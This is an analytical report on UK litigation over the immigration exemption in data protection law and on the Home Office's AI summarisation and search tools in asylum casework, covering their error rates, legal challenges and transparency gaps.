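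### The 2021 ruling and its limited effect

The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision on 26 May 2021. Lord Justice Warby, who gave the main judgment, began with the wording of Article 23(2). EU legislators had added the list of eight matters when they replaced the older data protection directive, which had nothing similar. If general principles elsewhere in the law were enough, as the government argued, the list would have no real purpose. He read the list as a condition that any exemption had to meet to be valid.

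Warby found support in five judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, mostly about the retention of phone and internet records. The court had repeatedly said that laws restricting data rights must themselves contain clear, binding rules and safeguards. It had required this even where the law only authorised a minister to act, so Supperstone's distinction between restricting a right and permitting others to restrict it did not help the government.

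The outcome was then simple, because the exemption contained no specific provision on any of the eight matters. The Home Office had draft internal guidance and the Commissioner had published advice, but neither had the force of law. Warby thought Parliament might reasonably decide that some of the listed matters were irrelevant to immigration. Parliament had never considered the question, because the government believed this was not required.

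The Court of Appeal did not decide whether the exemption was disproportionate, although ORG's press release, *Immigration Exemption judged unlawful, excessive, wrong by Court of Appeal*, called it "excessive" in its title. The court agreed with Supperstone that the exemption served an important public interest.

The court had not yet decided on a remedy when it ruled on the exemption, so press accounts were wrong to say that the ruling gave people full access to their records. On 29 October, in *Open Rights Group v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), it suspended the effect of its decision until 31 January 2022. It accepted that officials would face huge disruption if they had to review cases without the exemption at once, and that the law needed to be revised rather than removed. ORG and the3million asked the court to end the exemption immediately for at least private organisations.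 The court refused, partly because landlords, employers and transport companies have immigration duties of their own and many could not easily get legal advice. Even without the immigration exemption, the Home Office could often have relied on other exemptions, such as the one for crime.

### Why a policy document did not cure the defect

The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court. It remade the exemption through regulations that took effect on 31 January 2022 and were a real improvement. Only the Secretary of State could now use the exemption; landlords and airlines no longer could. Officials had to consider each case individually, record their reasons and tell the person, unless doing so might harm immigration control.

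The regulations left most of the detail to an "immigration exemption policy document", which the Home Office would write and publish. Its officials had to "have regard" to this document. The Commissioner had warned ministers in late 2021 that the safeguards belonged in the regulations themselves. In a joint briefing with ORG, the3million (2022) told the parliamentary committee responsible for checking regulations that the draft did not deal with the court's objections. In *Leave to Remain*, the legal academic Erdos (2023) recalled also having doubts about the new version.

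ORG and the3million sued again, and Mr Justice Saini ruled in their favour on 29 March 2023. The document contained sensible rules, such as an instruction that officials weigh the person's rights against the harm to immigration control. But the Home Office could have deleted that instruction without asking Parliament, because the regulations did not require the document to include it. A duty to have regard to a policy is also weak, because an official may consider the policy properly and then do the opposite. An applicant could not have sued for breach of her data rights merely because the official had not followed the document.

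The government's subtler argument was that the safeguard lay in the duty to have such a document, publish it, keep it under review and consider it, rather than in what the document contained. Saini replied that "where the content is not prescribed, safeguards are not provided". He was also unconvinced that binding rules would be too rigid for such varied work, since detailed and flexible rules with legal force already govern many other areas.

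Saini accepted three of the claimants' six complaints. He agreed that the regulations lacked proper safeguards against abuse, made no provision about the risks to people's rights, and did not expressly require officials to balance those rights against the harm to immigration control. He rejected the complaints that "effective immigration control" was too vague, that the regulations did not specify the exemption's scope and users, and that the regulations needed their own limits on storage. The Commissioner had supported only the complaints about safeguards and risks.

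The government appealed and lost again on 11 December 2023. In *The3Million v SSHD* (2023), Lord Justice Singh, with whom the other two judges agreed, said that the safeguards had to be specific, legally binding and open to scrutiny by Parliament. A policy document might be specific, but it met neither of the other two requirements. Ministers had in effect asked Parliament to approve a power to restrict people's rights while they kept control of the conditions for using it. The court also found that Parliament had not seen a proper assessment of the risks to people's rights when it approved the regulations, because the only assessment was in an unpublished note. The court left open whether the balancing test had to be explicit.

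The dispute is arguably about more than form, because the policy document would protect people about as well as binding rules only if caseworkers followed it faithfully, and the record of use gives little reason to rely on that. Officials relied on the exemption in a larger share of cases in the first five months of the version with the policy document than in the first year of the original. These figures do not prove that the new safeguards failed, since the periods differ in length and the requests may have differed too, but nothing in them suggests that officials used the exemption more sparingly.

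The Commissioner again supported the claimants on the main points. The Commissioner and the claimants also opposed the government's request for about six months to change the law, and the court allowed three months.

### The 2024 regulations

According to Hansard (2024), ministers laid new regulations before Parliament on 31 January 2024. The regulations took effect in March, days before the court's deadline, so the exemption never lapsed, although the Court of Appeal had twice ruled it unlawful.

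*The Data Protection Act 2018 (Amendment of Schedule 2 Exemptions) Regulations 2024* ended the policy document's legal role and put the safeguards into the law. Officials must now decide separately on each right they want to restrict, and afresh each time. They may restrict a right only if respecting it would create a substantial risk to immigration control, that risk outweighs the harm to the person, and the restriction is necessary and proportionate. They must also consider the person's human rights and any vulnerability, the welfare of children, and the UK's duties towards refugees and victims of trafficking.

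| | 2018 version | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Any organisation handling data for immigration control | The Secretary of State | The Secretary of State |
| Risk to immigration control | Likely prejudice | Likely prejudice | Substantial risk of prejudice |
| Balancing against the person's interests | Only under general law | In the policy document | In the regulations |
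| Duty to record reasons | None in the exemption | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to tell the person | Only under general law | Yes, unless this may cause prejudice | Yes, unless this may cause prejudice |

Much of this responds to the rulings ORG and the3million had won. The new version includes the express balancing test that Saini wanted, though the Court of Appeal had not required it. The regulations also require officials to consider human rights, the Refugee Convention and the person's vulnerability, as counsel for the Commissioner had suggested. They do not define "effective immigration control" or set a fixed limit on storage, because the courts had rejected the claimants' complaints on both points.

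The applicant whom the Home Office has confused with an overstayer is better protected than she was in 2018, but she may still never learn of the mistake. An official who believes the note can still conclude that disclosure would create a substantial risk, and can decline to tell her that the exemption was used for the same reason. The record of reasons would help a court or the Commissioner check the decision, but somebody must first suspect a problem. In the Lords debate on the draft regulations, the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Hamwee objected that the problem was much wider than tipping off people whom enforcement officers were about to visit (Hansard, *Data Protection Act 2018 (Amendment of Schedule 2 Exemptions) Regulations 2024 Debate*, 2024).

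A similar challenge would now be harder to bring. The Court of Appeal could overrule part of an Act of Parliament in 2021 only because the UK GDPR, as former EU law, still took priority over older British legislation. That priority lapsed at the end of 2023, a change that SOAS's *Draft Data Protection Act 2018 (Amendment of Schedule 2 Exemptions) Regulations 2024* (2024) cited in arguing that data rights had become weaker. Courts can still quash regulations if a minister exceeds the powers Parliament granted, so Article 23 probably still limits what the Home Secretary can do through them. If Parliament passed a broad new exemption in an Act, the argument that succeeded in 2021 would probably fail.

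## AI tools in asylum and immigration casework

Home Office caseworkers use two AI tools to help them handle asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, and Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the claimant's country. A claimant who requests her file may therefore be requesting text written by software. Both tools run on GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which presents the results of a six-month investigation. The Home Office rolled out APS to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025. ACS became operational on 27 April 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

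Neither tool scores a claim or recommends an outcome, and the dispute is about what the caseworker reads first. The caseworker makes the decision, so it is only partly automated as long as their role is meaningful.

### One claim through ACS and APS

A claimant explains her case in a long interview, which staff usually record and type up. The transcript can exceed 50 pages, and the caseworker who decides the claim may not have conducted the interview. The caseworker must first determine whether the claimant has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that would cause her to fear persecution, and whether she does fear it. The caseworker then considers whether persecution is reasonably likely if she returns. The courts require caseworkers to take everything material into account.

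Suppose a claimant says that police detained her twice for attending opposition rallies, and mentions halfway through the transcript that they also asked about her church. ACS writes a summary that covers the rallies but omits the church. The caseworker, who now thinks of this as a political case, asks APS what risks opposition supporters face. APS searches the Home Office's country policy notes and its replies to earlier requests for country information, then writes an answer. The answer may accurately describe the risks to opposition supporters, but the caseworker has not asked about the risks to Christians.

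Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a March 2026 legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, says that a language model summarising a text may invent a fact, neglect the middle of a long text, misjudge what is relevant, misread an ambiguous phrase or miss something the speaker only implied. APS has a further problem because the policy notes it summarises are already summaries. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) calls APS's answers "summaries of summaries" and warns that the notes are slow to reflect events. A caseworker who read the notes directly would get the same outdated information, but without a further layer of selection.

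The claimant is most likely to notice that the church is missing, but she never sees the summary. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that she can correct the transcript. The asylum minister, Anna Turley, wrote in August that claimants are "not specifically told" about the use of AI. The caseworker has both documents but will find the omission only by reading the transcript closely, and the summaries in the pilot gave no references to the transcript. The Home Office's regular quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered all the evidence, but not the summary itself. If the Home Office refuses the claim, a lawyer may notice that the church is missing from the letter and raise it on appeal, without knowing whether the software omitted it or the caseworker overlooked it.

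### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested both tools before the rollout by comparing caseworkers who had a tool with others who did not. It published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | ACS | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
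| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that the task took about 72 minutes without ACS and 49 with it. Illingworth argues that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This claim is too strong, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read all 50 pages faster, and users described the summary as a refresher. But the evaluation has no data on how much of each transcript people read, so it cannot show whether they read faster or read less.

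Specialists checked every ACS summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then sampled decisions from both groups and found similar quality, but this finding applies only to summaries that a specialist had approved. The pilot did not test the effect of unscreened summaries, which caseworkers have received since April 2026.

ORG also cites the pilot's finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the ACS summaries and 5% were not confident in the accuracy of APS. The surveys had 26 and 39 responses respectively, so these percentages represent about six people and two people. The surveys measured confidence rather than errors, and the Home Office published no count of APS's wrong answers.

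The department acknowledged other limits. It had chosen the offices because they were available, caseworkers logged their own times, and the ACS pilot was too small to test for different outcomes across all groups of claimants. It recommended fixing known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring the tools closely in the early stages and evaluating them fully afterwards.

### What ORG's investigation found

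ORG worked with two MPs, Labour's Bell Ribeiro-Addy and the Greens' Carla Denyer, who tabled eleven written questions between March and August 2026 and wrote to the minister. Its other sources were letters from Turley and her predecessor, Alex Norris, and six responses to freedom of information requests. Illingworth counts ten requests, five of which the Home Office refused because answering would cost too much. In a separate case, the Information Commissioner upheld the department's refusal to release information about the pilot evaluation. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) cites exemptions for policymaking and for information others had provided in confidence. Some of the secrecy was therefore lawful, but it still prevents outsiders from judging the tools.

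The most important disclosure was that Home Office specialists failed 45 of the 203 ACS summaries, or 22%, that they checked between April and July 2026, after the rollout. They passed 139, which leaves 19 unexplained. According to Illingworth, who cites the department's replies, summaries that fail or that a checker flags go to a second review. Specialists reviewed 56 at that stage and failed 30, which is 54% of the 56 but 15% of the original 203. If all 45 initial failures went to the second review, 11 other summaries did too.

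The two rates overlap, so adding them together would count some summaries twice. If the second review overrules the initial check, 15% is the better estimate of unusable summaries. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes ORG as describing both rates as "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%, while acknowledging that it was unclear what counted as a failure.

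The comparison is weaker than it looks because the pilot and the later test treated omissions differently. In September the Home Office explained that a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency with the facts. Specialists also score relevance, including whether the summary omits the most important facts from the interview, but a poor relevance score alone does not cause a failure. In the pilot, they removed summaries with missing information. The later test may therefore be stricter about usefulness and more lenient about omissions. The summary that left out the church could pass if everything in it was true and a specialist still found it useful. It is also unclear whether the pilot used the same model, because no published government document names it.

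At least 15% of the sampled summaries still failed a test that the Home Office designed itself. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate is probably between about 11% and 20% based on the second review, or between about 17% and 28% based on the initial check. The figures overstate the problem if specialists deliberately chose difficult cases, and understate it if they chose simple ones.

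ORG also objects that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of summaries. This figure is based on an average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 over four months, but the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS produced for those cases. ACS was also operational for only about three of the four months, which would make the share nearer 0.4%. The size of a sample matters far more than its share of the total when estimating an error rate, and 203 summaries are enough for a rough estimate. The objection is much stronger as a criticism of quality control, because almost every summary reached a caseworker unchecked.

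Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth takes the low number as a sign that the inbox misses problems, since people often don't report them. Underreporting is also awkward for a department that relies on caseworkers to catch mistakes. If even a tenth of the summaries were unusable, caseworkers must have received far more than seven bad ones.

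APS now receives even less checking. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) shows Norris telling MPs in April that specialists were still testing it, but Turley confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. ORG complains of contradictory answers, though these two may reflect a change of policy. The Home Office has also refused to release the prompts, which specify what the model should include, and has no plans for an independent audit. Neither tool is on the algorithmic transparency register, though the department says it is completing the records retrospectively.

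ORG's weakest inference concerns efficiency. It calculated that the average number of initial asylum decisions per month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. These figures count against any claim that the tools have visibly sped up the system, but they do not show that the tools slowed it down. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, reports that the number of cases awaiting a decision had already fallen from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to below 50,000 in November 2025, so there may have been fewer cases to decide. Caseworkers were also leaving at a rate of 42% a year in 2024–25. In addition, the average wait rises when an office clears its oldest cases. Even if the pilot's time savings held, they would be about an hour per case.

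### The legal opinion

Allen, Masters and Jackson thought that helping caseworkers consider every material fact more efficiently would almost certainly be a legitimate aim for AI tools in asylum work. But they objected that the Home Office had not properly assessed whether the tools preserved those facts.

Procedural fairness is the principle that people should be able to respond to the material on which the state decides their case. ACS and APS create new text, which may leave out something crucial. The barristers therefore concluded that claimants have a right to know that the Home Office uses AI on their claims and how it does so, and to receive the output. They considered it likely to be unlawful to keep this from claimants. In another answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the government says that it gives claimants no details of its processes or tools and that AI has not changed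 this. The AI output differs from caseworkers' private notes because a caseworker who writes notes has at least read or heard the evidence.

Public law also requires a department to make reasonable enquiries before it acts. The barristers considered this duty especially demanding here, and thought it covered the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of bias and alternatives to them. A decision could be unlawful if the caseworker relied on a summary that omitted relevant evidence or contained a serious factual error. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a rigorous assessment before the UK returns someone who may face torture, and the barristers thought an assessment with such risks and no adequate safeguards would be unlikely to meet that standard.

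On data protection, they reasoned that a summary of someone's interview is personal data, which the Home Office must keep accurate. The Home Office would break the law if ACS produced inaccurate summaries, and if claimants got no explanation of the tool or could not see the output to correct it. Officials could try to withhold the summary under the immigration exemption even if a claimant asked for it.

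The equality argument is weaker. Public bodies must consider how their policies affect groups such as disabled people and ethnic minorities. The barristers could not be satisfied that the Home Office had done so because it had published no equality impact assessment, but the lack of a published assessment is not evidence of a breach. In Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), Norris replied that the department had completed equality and data protection assessments before the pilots and intended to publish an updated equality assessment after the rollout. Illingworth reported in late October that the equality assessments were still unpublished.

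The barristers also assessed the tools against the AI Playbook, the government's February 2025 guidance for departments, which tells officials to understand a tool's limits, keep meaningful human control, choose the right tool and be open. The barristers found no measurement of APS's accuracy, no sign that the Home Office had considered a solution without AI, and no consultation with civil society that ORG knew of. The Playbook is not legislation, but they argued that it helps to show what existing legal duties require. Their assumption that APS, like ACS, gave no references to its sources looks wrong, because pilot users said that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries.

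The Electronic Immigration Network reported that the opinion could help claimants challenge decisions. The opinion is advice to a campaigning client, not a court ruling. The barristers worked from public information before ACS went live, and several of their conclusions depend on facts that only the Home Office could supply. ORG nevertheless took the argument to Parliament in June, when Alsherif and Deen (2026) told MPs and peers in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that the tools could be unlawful.

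### Whether caseworkers can catch the errors

The Home Office's main reply is that people decide asylum claims. In Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), Norris states that caseworkers cannot use ACS to decide a claim and must read all the evidence. This partly answers the barristers, who had found no clear guidance saying this, but it does not show that caseworkers have time to read it all.

The best evidence on caseworkers' working conditions comes from John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. In a survey from summer 2025, 84% of caseworkers said senior managers prioritised quantity, and 2% said quality. Caseworkers who left had typically been in the job for about 11 months. Most respondents thought two hours was too short for an interview. Inspectors found cases in which interviewers had asked claimants to limit their answers, and even a perfect summary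 of such an interview would omit what the claimant had no chance to say.

Tuckett said the use of AI in asylum casework was "in its infancy" and found that APS varied in effectiveness and reliability. Of the 138 caseworkers who gave an opinion on the accuracy and relevance of the AI tools they had used, 72 were positive and 21 negative. Inspectors also found that staff had misused Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters, although the Home Office does not permit Copilot for that work. Managers said they had dealt with the misuse. It is still a reason for caution about safeguards that rely mainly on instructions to staff.

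The inspection also supports an argument in the Home Office's favour. In the year to October 2025, before the ACS rollout, only 54% of sampled decisions met the department's quality standard. Hurried caseworkers miss facts even without the software, and a good summary might draw their attention to some of them. The pilot did not compare caseworkers who use unscreened summaries with caseworkers who use none, which would be the fair comparison.

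ORG and the barristers want the inspector to examine both tools. Tuckett's inspection, which ended before ACS went live, dealt with AI only briefly. ORG said in October that no one had independently inspected the tools.

### Case prioritisation and suspected sham marriages

Other Home Office software helps determine whom officials look at. On 27 October 2026 ORG published a wider survey by Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, based on existing research, expert interviews and documents from freedom of information requests. Chiusi describes Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) as an opaque tool for prioritising and assessing cases. Documents that Privacy International obtained in 2024 show that IPIC uses data including health markers, ethnicity and criminal convictions to recommend actions, such as returning someone to their home country. Officials must explain in writing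 why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, which makes accepting easier even when the recommendation is poor. The Home Office redacted the documents, so it remains unclear how the tool weighs the data.

More is publicly known about the system that screens couples who plan to marry. Registrars refer certain couples to the Home Office, and software rates each couple green or red, with red meaning a possible sham marriage. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) reported that the version in use from April 2019 was developed using machine learning on three years of earlier referrals. If officials had been unduly suspicious of some groups in those years, the model could reproduce that bias. The Home Office's equality assessment raised the possibility of indirect discrimination, where a rule applied to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Public Law Project's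 *Home Office refuses to explain secret sham marriage algorithm* (2021) names nationality as one of the factors and warns that staff may rely too heavily on the result.

A couple wrongly flagged for a sham marriage investigation can suffer serious harm. CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, describes a couple whom officials reportedly ruled non-compliant because they had not supplied six months of statements for a bank account that was four months old. Couples ruled non-compliant cannot marry and have to start the process again. In another case, officials detained a man for four months before they accepted that his relationship was genuine. These cases show how an investigation can harm couples, but there is no sign that the software flagged either couple, so they are not evidence of how often it errs. CHRGJ found little information on how the system works in practice or how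 well it detects sham marriages.

Chiusi's survey also covers age estimation for asylum seekers, phone searches, live facial recognition, drones, satellites, surveillance towers and Cerberus, a programme meant to predict threats at the border. Some are in use and others are on trial. Chiusi argues that they rely on technologies known for bias. That is a reason to test each system, but it does not show how any of them performs. Open Rights Group's *AI being embedded across immigration system in ‘near total secrecy’* adds that officials routinely cite national security when they refuse to release information.

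Chiusi makes five recommendations:

- stop treating migration as a technical problem that AI can fix
- ban undemocratic uses, such as mass live surveillance of public spaces, and strictly regulate high-risk systems before deployment
- strengthen freedom of information law, narrow the definition of national security and create a robust public register of government AI tools
- reduce corporate influence and dependence on foreign suppliers
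- challenge anti-immigration politics as well as the technology

ORG is also campaigning to ban AI in immigration decisions. Open Rights Group's *Invite your MP to ORG's event on AI in immigration* (2026) asked supporters to send their MPs to a briefing on 13 October, the day after ORG published its findings on ACS and APS. Alongside those findings, ORG called on the Home Office to suspend both tools, help the claimants affected, and commission and publish an independent audit. It opposes any use of AI in asylum decisions without proper consultation and full compliance with the law and human rights principles. A summarising tool that passed an audit and showed its output to claimants might meet those conditions, but a ban would still rule it out.
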